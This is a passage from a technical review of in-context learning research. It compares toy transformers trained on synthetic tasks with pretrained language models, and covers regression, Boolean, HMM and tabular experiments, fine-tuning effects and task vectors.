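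Learning a word from sentences is also narrower than learning any task from input-output pairs. Wang and colleagues tested the small models only on word learning, so their results don't show whether the episodes would help with classifying reviews or answering science questions. Minnow's episodes vary much more in content than Hahn and Goyal's function lists, which taught a model little beyond their own format, but both train only one kind of inference.

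### Behaviours that researchers have not yet tested

Published work does not appear to have tested how example order, prompt format, random labels, or consistent invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" affect in-context learning in models trained without episodes on TinyStories, BabyLM or filtered text. Charpentier and Samuel draw new examples for each run, but this changes both the selection and the order, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. Minnow comes closest to testing invented labels, but it uses episodic training and no labels. The flipped-label test on TinyStories models used only one size of network, so it can't show whether examples gain influence relative to word meaning as networks get larger.

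These tests would take little compute because they don't require training a new model. Eldan and Li released TinyStories models with 1 to 33 million parameters, all trained on the same kind of story. The models accept 512 tokens of context, enough for about 50 of the happy-or-sad pairs. An experimenter could use these pairs to compare ten orderings of each of ten sets of examples, then replace the labels with random, flipped or invented ones.

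## How do ordinary pretrained models handle synthetic tasks without further training?

Suppose a pretrained checkpoint labels 85% of new Boolean vectors correctly after extra training on a synthetic task. The training added 35 points if the original model was guessing, but only 5 if it already scored 80%. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by testing the same checkpoint before the extra training, with the same prompts and number of examples.

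Several groups have tested unmodified models on Boolean functions, regression, hidden Markov sequences and formal languages. The models usually do better than simple guessing rules, and in some settings they come close to the best possible prediction. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may well do better.

### Numbers and bits as text

A toy regression model receives a whole input vector in one step, as numerical values, while a language model has to read the same vector as text. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, put each input value on its own line after a label such as "Feature 1:", followed by a line for the output, with a gap between examples. They rounded inputs to two decimal places to save money and context, and told the models to answer with only a number.

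The tokenizer affects what the model has to learn about numbers. Some tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so "13.72" becomes five tokens. Others group up to three digits, which gives "13", "." and "72". The tokens themselves don't show that 72 is closer to 71 than to 15, so the model must have learned this in pretraining. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, and a wrong first digit can cause a large error in an otherwise good estimate. A poor regression score can therefore come from trouble with reading or writing numbers, even if the model has learned from the examples.

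Writing the task as text also makes the input much longer. In Garg and colleagues' task, 40 examples and a question take up 81 positions in the toy model's input. As text, the same 860 numbers take well over 3,000 tokens.

Boolean vectors avoid the problems of rounding and magnitude. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) gave language models each bit as a separate token. The language models still had to match each bit in one example with the bit in the same position in the next, whereas the toy models received each vector as a single input.

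### Boolean functions and nearest neighbours

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on two classes of function. A conjunction outputs 1 only when certain bits have the required values, such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0". A majority function outputs the more common value among the bits it depends on. They prompted each model to act as a learning algorithm without naming the type of function. They used 100 different functions for each number of examples.

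With up to 7 bits, all three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar earlier input. GPT-4 also did slightly better than this method with 15 bits.

Nearest neighbours is a modest baseline, however. In the toy experiments, with 28-bit inputs, it scored 81.3% on conjunctions, while a transformer trained on such tasks scored 100%. On majority functions it scored 67.8%, below both a simple averaging method (80.9%) and the trained transformer (91.5%).

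Seven bits also allow only 128 inputs. If an experimenter drew 50 examples uniformly at random, the test input would already be among them about a third of the time, and the model could copy the answer. With 15 bits, this would happen about 0.15% of the time. GPT-4's lead at 15 bits is therefore better evidence of generalisation than the results at 7 bits, but it is small and only one model had it.

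### Linear and non-linear regression

Vacareanu and colleagues gave 12 language models 50 examples of a regression task and asked for the next output, repeating each test with 100 random seeds. In one linear task, only one of the three inputs affected the output. These are the mean absolute errors:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
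| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The weights came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100 and the inputs from a standard normal distribution, so always answering zero would give an error of about 40. Rounding an input to two decimals changes it by 0.0025 on average. With a typical weight of 50, that produces an error of 0.125. So linear regression's error is about what rounding alone would cause, and Claude 3 Opus came close to that limit.

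GPT-4's lead over gradient boosting and random forests is less impressive than it seems, because those methods usually approximate a straight line with steps. Linear regression is the fairer standard, and GPT-4's error was about 19 times larger than linear regression's. Even Claude 3's low error doesn't show that it estimated the weights, because a model could instead identify the one relevant input and interpolate between the two nearest examples, which is nearly exact on a straight line.

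The models also did well on non-linear functions. To reduce the chance that a model had seen the function before, Vacareanu and colleagues invented new ones, including

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

with x between 0 and 100. Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models. But the models struggled when the outputs came from randomly initialised neural networks, although they generally still beat simple rules such as predicting the average.

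### Hidden Markov sequences

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models from the Qwen and Llama families on sequences generated by HMMs. It covered 234 HMM settings, with 2 to 64 hidden states and 2 to 64 symbols, and used 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols for each setting. The models had to predict the next symbol after reading 4 to 2,048 symbols. Each prompt was one continuous sequence, without the abrupt jumps between examples found in GINC prompts.

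The researchers compared the models with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states and was given the true probabilities. The models' accuracy approached Viterbi's when the sequences were fairly predictable and the HMM mixed quickly, meaning that its starting state soon had little influence on later states. This influence is multiplied by roughly a number called λ₂ at each step, so after ten steps about 0.1% of it remains if λ₂ is 0.5, but 90% if λ₂ is 0.99. With slow mixing or high randomness, the models converged much later or not at all. Viterbi was also less accurate in these settings.

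The best prediction averages over all the hidden states, so the true ceiling may be somewhat higher than Viterbi's accuracy, which Dai and colleagues describe as the theoretical optimum. Suppose Viterbi picks a state with probability 0.4 that always produces "x", while two other states, each with probability 0.3, always produce "y". Viterbi would predict "x", but "y" has probability 0.6.

The good results also came mostly from settings that require little inference about hidden states. When mixing was fast, a predictor that knew the true probabilities but looked only at the last symbol did nearly as well as Viterbi. In one setting with 8 states and 8 symbols, Qwen2.5-7B did better than a method that counts pairs of neighbouring symbols. The model may have used a longer history or made better use of a few observations.

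Even so, the pretrained models learned many new HMMs from sequences of a few hundred to 2,000 symbols, while transformers trained on GINC failed on new concepts even with long prompts. The formats differ, but this suggests that GINC's narrow training data, rather than the HMM structure itself, prevented its models from learning new transition tables.

### Formal languages

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks, with 1.89 million test predictions per model. Eight tasks require a yes-or-no answer. In the reversal task, for example, the model must decide whether the text after "#" is the text before it written backwards, as in "abca#acba". Other tasks involve checking the parity of a binary string, a path through a maze or the balance of a vending machine.

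De Wynter varied the number of examples from 0 to 100 and tried several kinds of instruction, including a control that replaced the instruction with random words. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most few-shot prompts contain. With that many examples, the random words worked about as well as the real instructions, which suggests the models relied mainly on the examples.

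The language models' average accuracy differed by up to 31% between closely related tasks, and traditional methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours beat that average on half of the tasks. Particular models or prompts may have done better than the average suggests. The study also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so its results are weak evidence of what current systems can do with the same tasks.

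With many examples, accuracy depended little on where examples appeared in the prompt or on the proportion of each label. This differs from early reports of large order effects in natural-language tasks, but those prompts were much shorter. A testbed meant to reproduce order sensitivity should therefore compare prompts of similar length.

### Where toy-trained regressors fail

Researchers know exactly what data a toy model trained on, so they can test it outside the range of that data. Naim and colleagues trained transformers on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b, with a, b and x all between −5 and 5, so the largest possible output in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When the test function was f(x) = 9x, their largest model was fairly accurate for outputs between −30 and 30. When the true value was above 30, the model's answer stayed near 30, and at even larger values its answers became erratic.

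*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) found similar limits for polynomials up to degree 6. The table shows the paper's mean squared errors for linear functions, after training with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. Kernel ridge regression is a standard curve-fitting method. The errors for guessing zero are calculated from the test distribution.

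| Coefficients in the test | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression | Guessing zero | Transformer's error relative to guessing zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.44 | 0.002% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.00009 | 1.78 | 2% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.0002 | 4.0 | 16% |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.0007 | 11.1 | 39% |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 | 44.4 | 61% |

Larger coefficients produce larger outputs, so some increase in error is natural. But the last column shows that the transformer's error also grows relative to the size of the outputs. Doubling the range makes this relative error about a thousand times larger.

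Part of the explanation is that a standard transformer rescales its final internal vector to a fixed range of sizes before converting it into an answer, which limits how large the answer can be. A model trained without this step had no such limit, but its error in the widest test was still 35.98. The model therefore had not learned a correct general rule whose answers were merely capped. Attention also became concentrated on very few positions when the question was far outside the training range. Spreading attention out did not solve the problem, so it remains uncertain whether this concentration is a cause.

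Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead of their size. They trained a transformer on 20-dimensional inputs confined to a 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it both in that subspace and in the one at right angles to it. In two dimensions, this would be like training on inputs of the form (x, 0) and also testing on inputs of the form (0, x). The transformer did well in the training subspace and much worse in the other, whereas least squares works equally well in both.

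This failure is unsurprising, since nothing in the network's training required it to use the missing directions, but it is strong evidence that the network was not running least squares. Even in the familiar subspace, least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the network once there were enough examples to determine the function. Liu, Grogan and colleagues likewise found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' squared error levelled off at about 0.00001, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent.

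### Do pretrained models fail in the same places?

The ceiling on numerical answers probably does not apply to language models. The final rescaling limits the size of the number a toy regressor can predict, whereas in a language model it limits how strongly the model can favour one token over another, and a string of digits can still represent a number of any size.

The other failures might appear in pretrained models too. One could check by multiplying every output in a regression prompt by 10, 100 and 1,000 and seeing whether the model's answer grows by the same factor, as a least-squares prediction would. Naim, Bolte and Asher ran this kind of test on toy models and found that the models' answers grew too slowly. The linear tasks of Vacareanu and colleagues don't test this, because they keep the same distributions of inputs and weights throughout. *Investigation into In-Context Learning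 Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) uses a more suitable design. It gives TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, linear functions with inputs between −α and α, and compares the model's errors with those of one step of gradient descent. Repeating this test over a wide range of α would show whether the errors jump as they do in toy models.

Out-of-range inputs are also harder to define for a language model, because nobody knows the full range of numerical patterns in its training text. Researchers can more easily draw the question from a different distribution than the examples. When de Wynter did this, accuracy fell as the two distributions became more different, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or used an automatically optimised instruction. Garg and colleagues' toy model handled such a shift well. Hill and colleagues suggest this was because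 the shift occurred within the prompt rather than between training and testing.

Toy models fail when the whole prompt is unlike their training data, while the known failures of pretrained models occur when the question is unlike the examples in the prompt. The tasks also differ, so we can't tell from these results whether the two kinds of model share weaknesses. For now, a toy regressor's failure on out-of-range data is a poor basis for predicting how a language model will behave.

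Parity would allow a closer comparison between toy and pretrained models. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' toy experiments, transformers scored 53.7% on functions that depend on the parity of two out of ten bits, even after 139 examples. A feedforward network trained on those examples scored 100%. De Wynter's tests of pretrained models include parity but use the same rule in every prompt. A matching test would use a new pair of bits for each prompt and write the vectors as text.

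### Familiar patterns or learning from the prompt?

A pretrained model may do well on these tasks because its training text contained similar numerical patterns, such as tables, price lists and exercises with answers. Researchers usually reply that they draw the functions at random, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues, for example, point out that there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits.

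That number exaggerates the difficulty, because their test functions came from a much smaller set. A conjunction can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possibilities for 7 bits. If the functions had been drawn from all 2¹²⁸ with equal probability, both labels would have been equally likely for every unseen input, so no method could have predicted them better than chance. Any model that generalises must therefore favour some functions over others.

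Language models can't have memorised the answers to randomly sampled inputs, since even 20 random inputs of 7 bits can form 2¹⁴⁰ different sequences, but they may still do better on familiar kinds of rule. The non-linear regression results are consistent with this. The models did very well on a rising line with waves, which resembles many real series of numbers even if nobody had written down that exact formula before. They did much worse on the outputs of random neural networks, which resemble little in ordinary text, although those functions may also be harder to learn from 50 examples.

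The HMM experiments give the best evidence of learning from the prompt, because the model can't predict the particular transition table in advance and must estimate the probabilities from the sequence. Models probably learn general methods in pretraining, such as counting recurring patterns, copying from similar cases, and continuing trends, and then apply them to new data. This is still task learning, because the specific mapping comes from the prompt, but it works better for some families of functions than others.

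A baseline measured on linear functions therefore can't replace one measured on Boolean functions or HMMs, and results from GPT-4 or Claude 3 can't replace results from the much smaller checkpoints that researchers usually train further, such as Pythia and SmolLM2. Researchers need to test each experiment's starting checkpoint on every task family in the experiment, including any held out from training.

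## What happens when a pretrained checkpoint is trained on synthetic in-context tasks?

Checkpoints trained on synthetic in-context tasks get better at those tasks and at some related real ones, but there is little evidence so far that this improves ordinary few-shot prompting in general. The experiments differ mainly in how much of the model researchers train. If they freeze the network and train only new input and output layers, success suggests that pretraining had already produced something useful for the task. If they train the whole network, it may learn a new method, which could carry over to natural tasks or damage the model's existing abilities.

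### A frozen network with new input and output layers

Bhattamishra and colleagues froze everything between the input and output layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the input layer with a small network that turns a whole Boolean input, such as 0110, into one vector, and used another small network to turn GPT-2's final vector into a label of 0 or 1. They trained these two networks on episodes that each used a newly drawn function. In their Minnow experiment, Wang and colleagues adjusted only two token vectors in Llama-3 8B.

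The new input layer handles one item at a time, so any comparison between the question and the earlier examples has to happen inside the frozen network. The experiment therefore tests whether the operations GPT-2 learned from text also work on unfamiliar vectors.

On conjunctions, frozen GPT-2 did somewhat better than the nearest-neighbour method but far worse than transformers trained entirely on such episodes, which had near-perfect accuracy. A network with the same architecture but frozen random weights did much worse, although its input and output layers had the same training.

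Pretraining clearly helped, but some of GPT-2's advantage over the random network could come from sharper attention rather than learned operations. Networks typically start with small weights, so their attention spreads almost evenly over the prompt. A stricter control would shuffle the entries within each of GPT-2's weight matrices, which keeps the sizes of the weights but scrambles their arrangement.

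GPT-2 failed when Bhattamishra and colleagues gave it Boolean tasks as text without training it on them, even with inputs of only 5 bits. A checkpoint can therefore score badly before such training and still contain operations the task needs. The new input layer probably helped by combining the bits into one vector and putting it in a form the frozen network could use.

### Heads that find the most similar example

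Frozen GPT-2 performed much like the nearest-neighbour method, so Bhattamishra and colleagues designed a task to test whether it could carry out that method exactly. Each prompt has 100 inputs. The first 20 have random labels, and each of the other 80 takes the label of the most similar earlier input. No simpler rule predicts these 80 labels, so the model has to find the right example and copy its label. Frozen GPT-2 predicted them almost perfectly, while the random network did little better than chance.

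Suppose the earlier inputs are 1100, with label 0, and 0010, with label 1, and the question is 1101. The question is more similar to 1100, so the answer is 0. An attention head can produce this answer by attending from the question to the label that follows 1100.

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that went to the correct label, averaged over the last 40 inputs of 80-input prompts. They counted a head as a nearest-neighbour head if this share was above 0.5, a demanding threshold given that evenly spread attention would give about 0.009. They consistently found 8 to 10 such heads among the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

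These heads resemble induction heads, except that they match similar items instead of identical ones. GPT-2 may therefore have acquired the ability by learning to copy from earlier text. Confirming this would require checking whether the same heads act as induction heads on ordinary text.

The frozen design is the safest way to use a checkpoint, because restoring the original input and output layers restores the original model exactly. For the same reason, it can't show whether training on synthetic tasks damages in-context learning. It also can't show whether that training transfers to language, since the new input layer accepts only Boolean vectors.

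### Logistic regression written in words

In *TART*, Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned every weight of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open language model, on logistic regression, the classification counterpart of the linear-regression task. They wrote the problems in English words so that the model could keep its usual vocabulary.

Each input is a list with 30 positions, each assigned one common word, such as "sports", "love" or "car". A position contains either its word or "null", with equal probability. For every sequence, the program draws 30 new weights from a normal distribution. If xⱼ is 1 when word j is present and −1 when it is replaced by "null", then

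probability of the label "positive" = σ(5 · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Because of the factor of 5, noise makes only about 2% of labels disagree with the sign of the sum. The words also lose their usual connection with the labels. "Love" may make "positive" more likely in one sequence and less likely in the next, so the model can predict labels only by using the earlier examples. Training ran for 10,000 steps, each on four sequences of 60 examples, for a total of 40,000 sequences.

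Bhatia and colleagues then tested the model on six natural datasets, including news topics, film reviews and spam messages, with 18 to 60 examples in the prompt. The tuned model did better at in-context learning than the original model on four of them, by up to 19%. On average, it was still 16.87% behind models fine-tuned on each dataset separately.

So training on arbitrary word lists helped with real English. But the test prompts had the same layout as the training sequences, so the model may have learned mainly to handle long lists of examples and to answer with a permitted label. Training another copy on the same lists with randomly assigned labels would test this, because it would teach the layout and the labels but no rule. If that copy improved just as much, the training on regression would not be the cause.

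Training on arbitrary rules might also weaken the influence of word meaning. That would help when the examples are more informative than the words, but could hurt on film reviews, where the model benefits from already knowing what "positive" means. Applying Gao and Gao's label-flipping calculation before and after training would show whether the influence of the examples (R) had risen or the influence of word meaning (P) had fallen.

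The main method in *TART* leaves the language model unchanged and adds a transformer with 22 million parameters. Bhatia and colleagues trained this module from scratch on logistic regression problems with 16 numbers per input. On real tasks, the language model turns each text into a vector, a standard statistical method compresses the vector to 16 numbers, and the module uses the labelled examples to predict the label of a new text. Across 14 text-classification tasks, the method was 18.4% better than in-context learning and within 3.1% of full fine-tuning.

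The module had never trained on text, so the language model's vectors must already have contained most of the information needed. Bhatia and colleagues found further support for this when a simple linear classifier fitted to the vectors closed up to 79% of the gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In these small models, weak few-shot performance seems to come less from poor understanding of the text than from poor use of the examples, which synthetic practice could improve. These results don't show that fine-tuning can teach the language model itself the module's procedure, and the tuned GPT-Neo's larger shortfall suggests that this is harder.

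### Three million synthetic tables

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, used far more data but trained fewer parameters. They started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, which has 12.8 million entries, their version trains 57,344 new parameters.

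Their training data came from about 3 million structural causal models, which are networks of variables that influence one another. The generator works as follows:

1. It draws a network in which each variable depends on earlier ones, plus random noise. The dependencies include smooth curves, abrupt steps and small decision trees.
2. It uses 5 to 50 variables as the columns of a table and another as the quantity to predict.
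3. It divides that quantity's range into 2 to 10 intervals at random points, then numbers the resulting classes in random order.
4. It runs new noise through the network to produce each row, with up to 1,024 labelled examples and 50 unlabelled questions.

For example, A could be pure noise, B a curved function of A plus noise, and C a mixture of A and B. The table would show A and B, and the class would depend on C. The causal structure never appears in the prompt, so the model has to learn from the rows how A and B relate to the class.

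Dong and colleagues save space by converting every number to an integer from 0 to 999. They subtract the column's mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by 120, add 500 and round. A value 1.5 standard deviations above the mean becomes 680, and a value 0.5 standard deviations below it becomes 440, so a row in class 1 with these two values might read "680,440|1". They compute the training loss only on the model's list of answers.

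This is episodic training, as in the toy tasks, but with a much wider family of functions and with numbers written as text. Many randomly generated tables contain almost no learnable pattern, and Dong and colleagues warn that training on them directly can fail, so they dropped any task on which a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did no better than chance. For roughly the first million tasks, they also kept only the questions that the forest answered correctly. They acknowledge that this may favour patterns that decision trees learn easily.

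### Accuracy on real tables

Dong and colleagues tested the model on 32 real datasets from fields such as finance, biology and healthcare. They removed the column names so the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of features such as blood pressure. The table gives average accuracy.

| Examples | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gain in points | GPT-5 mini | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8% | 58.4% | 6.6 | 57.8% | 59.1% |
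| 32 | 55.6% | 66.7% | 11.1 | 60.2% | 68.0% |
| 128 | 58.6% | 72.0% | 13.4 | 61.0% | 74.3% |
| 512 | 60.1% | 75.3% | 15.2 | 62.5% | 77.7% |

The paper's figure of about 15 points holds only with 256 or more examples. Some of the gain at 8 examples may come from familiarity with the layout or from a better habit of guessing the most common class. The gap between the tuned and original models widens as examples are added, which is stronger evidence of improved learning. Between 8 and 512 examples, the original model improved by 8.3 points and the tuned model by 16.9, close to the random forest's 18.6.

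The change in accuracy varied widely between datasets. With 512 examples, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 83.3% on a robot-navigation dataset and from 43.5% to 84.0% on a waveform-classification dataset. On a dataset about seismic activity in mines, it fell from 93.0% to 90.7%. Nearest neighbours and random forests both scored 92.8% there, so most rows probably belong to one class. Accuracy also fell on one of the two exchange-rate datasets, where the rows form a time series, whereas the rows in training were independent.

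This is good evidence of transfer from synthetic tables to real ones, because the original checkpoint was tested on the same kind of prompt and the training data included no real datasets. Dong and colleagues also compare their model with TabuLa-8B, a language model trained on real tables from the web, but the comparison doesn't show that synthetic tables are better training data than real ones. On the nine datasets with scores for both models at 32 examples, their model leads by an average of 2.1 points, but excluding one dataset on vehicles reduces the lead to 0.6. TabuLa-8B also started from Llama 3 instead of Qwen and could use the column names.

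### What happened to general ability

MMLU scores from before and after training measure its effect on exam questions, which are not in the tabular format. The last two columns show how much the examples in the prompt added to each model's accuracy.

| Examples | Qwen before | Qwen after | Added by examples, before | Added by examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% | 73.2% | – | – |
| 10 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
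| 50 | 75.8% | 75.4% | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

After 3 million synthetic training episodes, the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, and examples helped it on MMLU about as much as before. However, MMLU isn't a very sensitive test of few-shot learning, because answering a question about astronomy depends mostly on knowing astronomy, and examples add little beyond showing the format. Sentiment classification with invented labels would be a better test of whether the synthetic training carries over to language.

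Dong and colleagues also call the model robust to the order of examples, because reordering them left its performance unchanged on average. But order sensitivity is how much performance varies from one order to another, which can be large even if the average stays the same. At test time, the method also combines predictions from five shuffled versions of each prompt, which would hide some of the underlying model's sensitivity.

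Their tasks all involve choosing a class. Training a checkpoint to write numerical answers would give a closer comparison with Garg and colleagues' regression model, but a low loss would not necessarily mean a small numerical error. Ordinary next-token training scores each digit separately, so if the right answer is 5.00, then 4.99 has three wrong digits and 9.00 has only one. Researchers would therefore have to measure both the loss and the numerical error, as well as the checkpoint's few-shot performance on ordinary text before and after training.

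### How fine-tuning can erase in-context learning

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has a single attention layer, whose attention weights are not normalised to add up to 1. A query-key matrix determines how much weight each position in the prompt receives, and a value matrix determines what information passes on from it. Lee and colleagues first train the model on regression episodes with many different functions, then fine-tune it on one target function, θ₀, with no examples in the prompt.

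If fine-tuning can change both matrices, one optimal solution is to store θ₀ in the value matrix and give every position the same weight. With n examples in the prompt, the prediction is then

(1/(n+1)) · [ θ₀·x + Σᵢ (θ₀·xᵢ + yᵢ/c) ]

where x is the question, xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and outputs of the examples, and c is a positive constant. With no examples, this reduces to θ₀·x, the best possible answer. With 20 examples, the question contributes only 1/21 of the average, and the other terms mostly cancel out because they are as often negative as positive. The model ends up predicting something near zero, even for the function it was fine-tuned on.

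Fine-tuning only the value matrix avoids most of this damage because the query-key matrix can still compare the question with the examples. The table applies Lee and colleagues' formulas to inputs of five numbers, with noise variance 0.1 and signal variance 1. The lowest possible squared error is 0.10, and always answering zero gives 1.10. "Many examples" means the limit as the number of examples grows, and the opposite function is −θ₀.

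| Training | Target function, no examples | Target function, many examples | Opposite function, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Then both matrices, without examples | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Then value matrix, without examples | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Then value matrix, with and without examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the last row, fine-tuning also includes prompts with examples of the target function. This improves few-shot predictions for the target function but worsens them for the opposite function.

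Lee and colleagues tested whether a real model shows the same pattern. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions from MMLU, then measured its accuracy with no examples (zero-shot) and with seven (few-shot). Full fine-tuning raised zero-shot accuracy on humanities but lowered few-shot accuracy. Fine-tuning only the value matrices raised zero-shot accuracy by a similar amount and preserved few-shot accuracy. Adding few-shot prompts to the training improved few-shot accuracy on humanities but lowered it on science and engineering questions. These results match the theory's predictions, but Lee and colleagues treat them as complementary evidence because the model may have been instruction-tuned.

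The analysis doesn't imply that synthetic in-context practice causes the same damage. In-context learning disappears in the second row because the fine-tuning prompts contain no examples, so learning to use examples doesn't reduce the loss. It does reduce the loss on synthetic episodes, and the simple model acquired in-context learning by training on a new function in every sequence. The MachineLearningLM results are consistent with this explanation, because LoRA also changed the query-key weights there and examples still helped on MMLU.

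The last row suggests that training on episodes from one narrow family, such as linear functions, might improve in-context learning for that family and weaken it for others. This goes beyond what Lee and colleagues prove, because their fine-tuning uses a single function, not a family. The risk is still a good reason to test tuned checkpoints on tasks very different from the synthetic training data.

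One comparison in *TART* can't show whether fine-tuning causes such damage, because it leaves out the original checkpoints. Bhatia and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on AG News had 25.77% lower accuracy on other datasets, on average, than models fine-tuned on those datasets. A model that learned nothing useful from AG News would score lower in this comparison even if fine-tuning had done it no harm.

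### What tuning does to the model's representations

Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents its inputs. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3 8B the same examples either as a prompt or as fine-tuning data. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line it fell. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but from the middle layers onwards the fine-tuned model's activations fell into two clusters, one for each label. With the examples in the prompt, the activations continued to reflect differences between inputs. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the clustering but didn't remove it.

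Clustering by label works for one fixed rule but discards details that another rule might need, which could explain how single-task fine-tuning harms other abilities. Episodic training should discourage this clustering, because the rule changes with every sequence and details that are irrelevant to one rule may matter for the next. Repeating the analysis on a checkpoint trained on many synthetic tasks would test this.

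Confavreux and colleagues found that when the two labels strictly alternated in the prompt, Llama-3 8B continued the alternation and gave every question the same answer, regardless of the numbers. Training on sequences with a regular label order could reinforce this behavior, so the examples in each episode should be in random order.

### Controls for separating the explanations

A gain after synthetic training has several possible causes, and each control below helps to isolate one of them.

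| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights, given the same extra training | Did pretraining contribute? |
| The original checkpoint, with the same prompts and numbers of examples | Was the ability already there? |
| Synthetic episodes with randomly assigned labels | Did the model learn more than the layout? |
| The same amount of natural data, with the same weights allowed to change | Did the synthetic content matter, or would other training have worked as well? |

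Natural data can serve as a control in two forms. Training on ordinary text would show how much the checkpoint changes from continued training alone. Training on real labelled examples, arranged as episodes, would show whether synthetic tasks have any advantage over natural ones. Both controls should have the same number of tokens as the synthetic data, and the episodes should also have the same number of examples per sequence.

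Comparisons with the original checkpoint should cover a range of shot counts. Lee and colleagues' model with five-number inputs, pretrained on sequences with 20 examples, has a larger error with one or two examples than with none, even before fine-tuning. Researchers who test only one shot count could mistake this effect for damage from fine-tuning, or miss damage that appears only with more examples.

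The random-weight control also has to suit the training method. It worked well for frozen GPT-2, but it would reveal little with LoRA, whose small updates probably couldn't turn a random 7-billion-parameter network into a working model. A fairer comparison for MachineLearningLM is a network trained from scratch on similar tables. The tabular transformer TabICL comes close, since MachineLearningLM uses its task generator. TabICL scored 57.4% with 8 examples, a point below the tuned Qwen model, but 80.9% with 512, more than 5 points above it. The comparison is not exact, because TabICL reads numbers directly and has an architecture built for tables. Still, it shows that a model can learn from tables without column names without being pretrained on text, so a high score on such tables is weak evidence that a checkpoint is using abilities it acquired from language.

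## Do testbeds and real models use the same internal mechanisms?

Researchers have not yet shown that testbeds and real models use the same internal mechanisms. In the closest comparison so far, a small regression model stored information about its task in a different place from language models, and less reliably. For most other mechanisms, researchers have measured only testbeds or only language models, or have measured the two in different ways.

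Similar behaviour can't settle the question, because very different procedures can produce similar accuracy curves. Suppose that inputs have three bits and the label is always the first bit. A model could predict labels in at least three ways:

- A Bayesian selector starts with a list of possible rules, discards those that conflict with the examples and averages the answers of the rest.
- A nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the example that differs from the question in the fewest bits.
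- A copying head repeats the label of an identical earlier input, and the model guesses if there is none.

With randomly drawn examples, the nearest-neighbour rule scores 82% after 5 examples, 91% after 10 and 98% after 20. Copying scores 74%, 87% and 97%. The selector's curve depends on which rules are on its list. If the list starts with all 256 possible rules, equally weighted, the curve is identical to the copying curve, because the rules that fit the examples are evenly split on any input that hasn't appeared yet.

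The selector behaves differently with a shorter list. Suppose the list contains only two rules, "the label is the first bit" and "the label is the last bit". The prompt has two examples, 110 with label 1 and 001 with label 0, so only the first-bit rule fits.

| Question | Bayesian selector | Nearest neighbour | Copying head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | guess |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | guess |

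The selector and the nearest-neighbour rule agree on all eight possible questions except 101 and 010, so an experimenter has to choose those two deliberately to tell the rules apart. Even then, the answers show only which rule the model follows, not which parts of the network carry it out. Researchers investigate that by changing the network's internal activity and observing how its answers change.

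### Task vectors in language models

A task vector is an internal activation that summarises the task shown in the prompt and can trigger that task when inserted into another prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested for one as follows:

1. They gave a model examples and a stand-in question, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. They saved the activation at the last arrow after one of the middle layers.
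3. They gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one.

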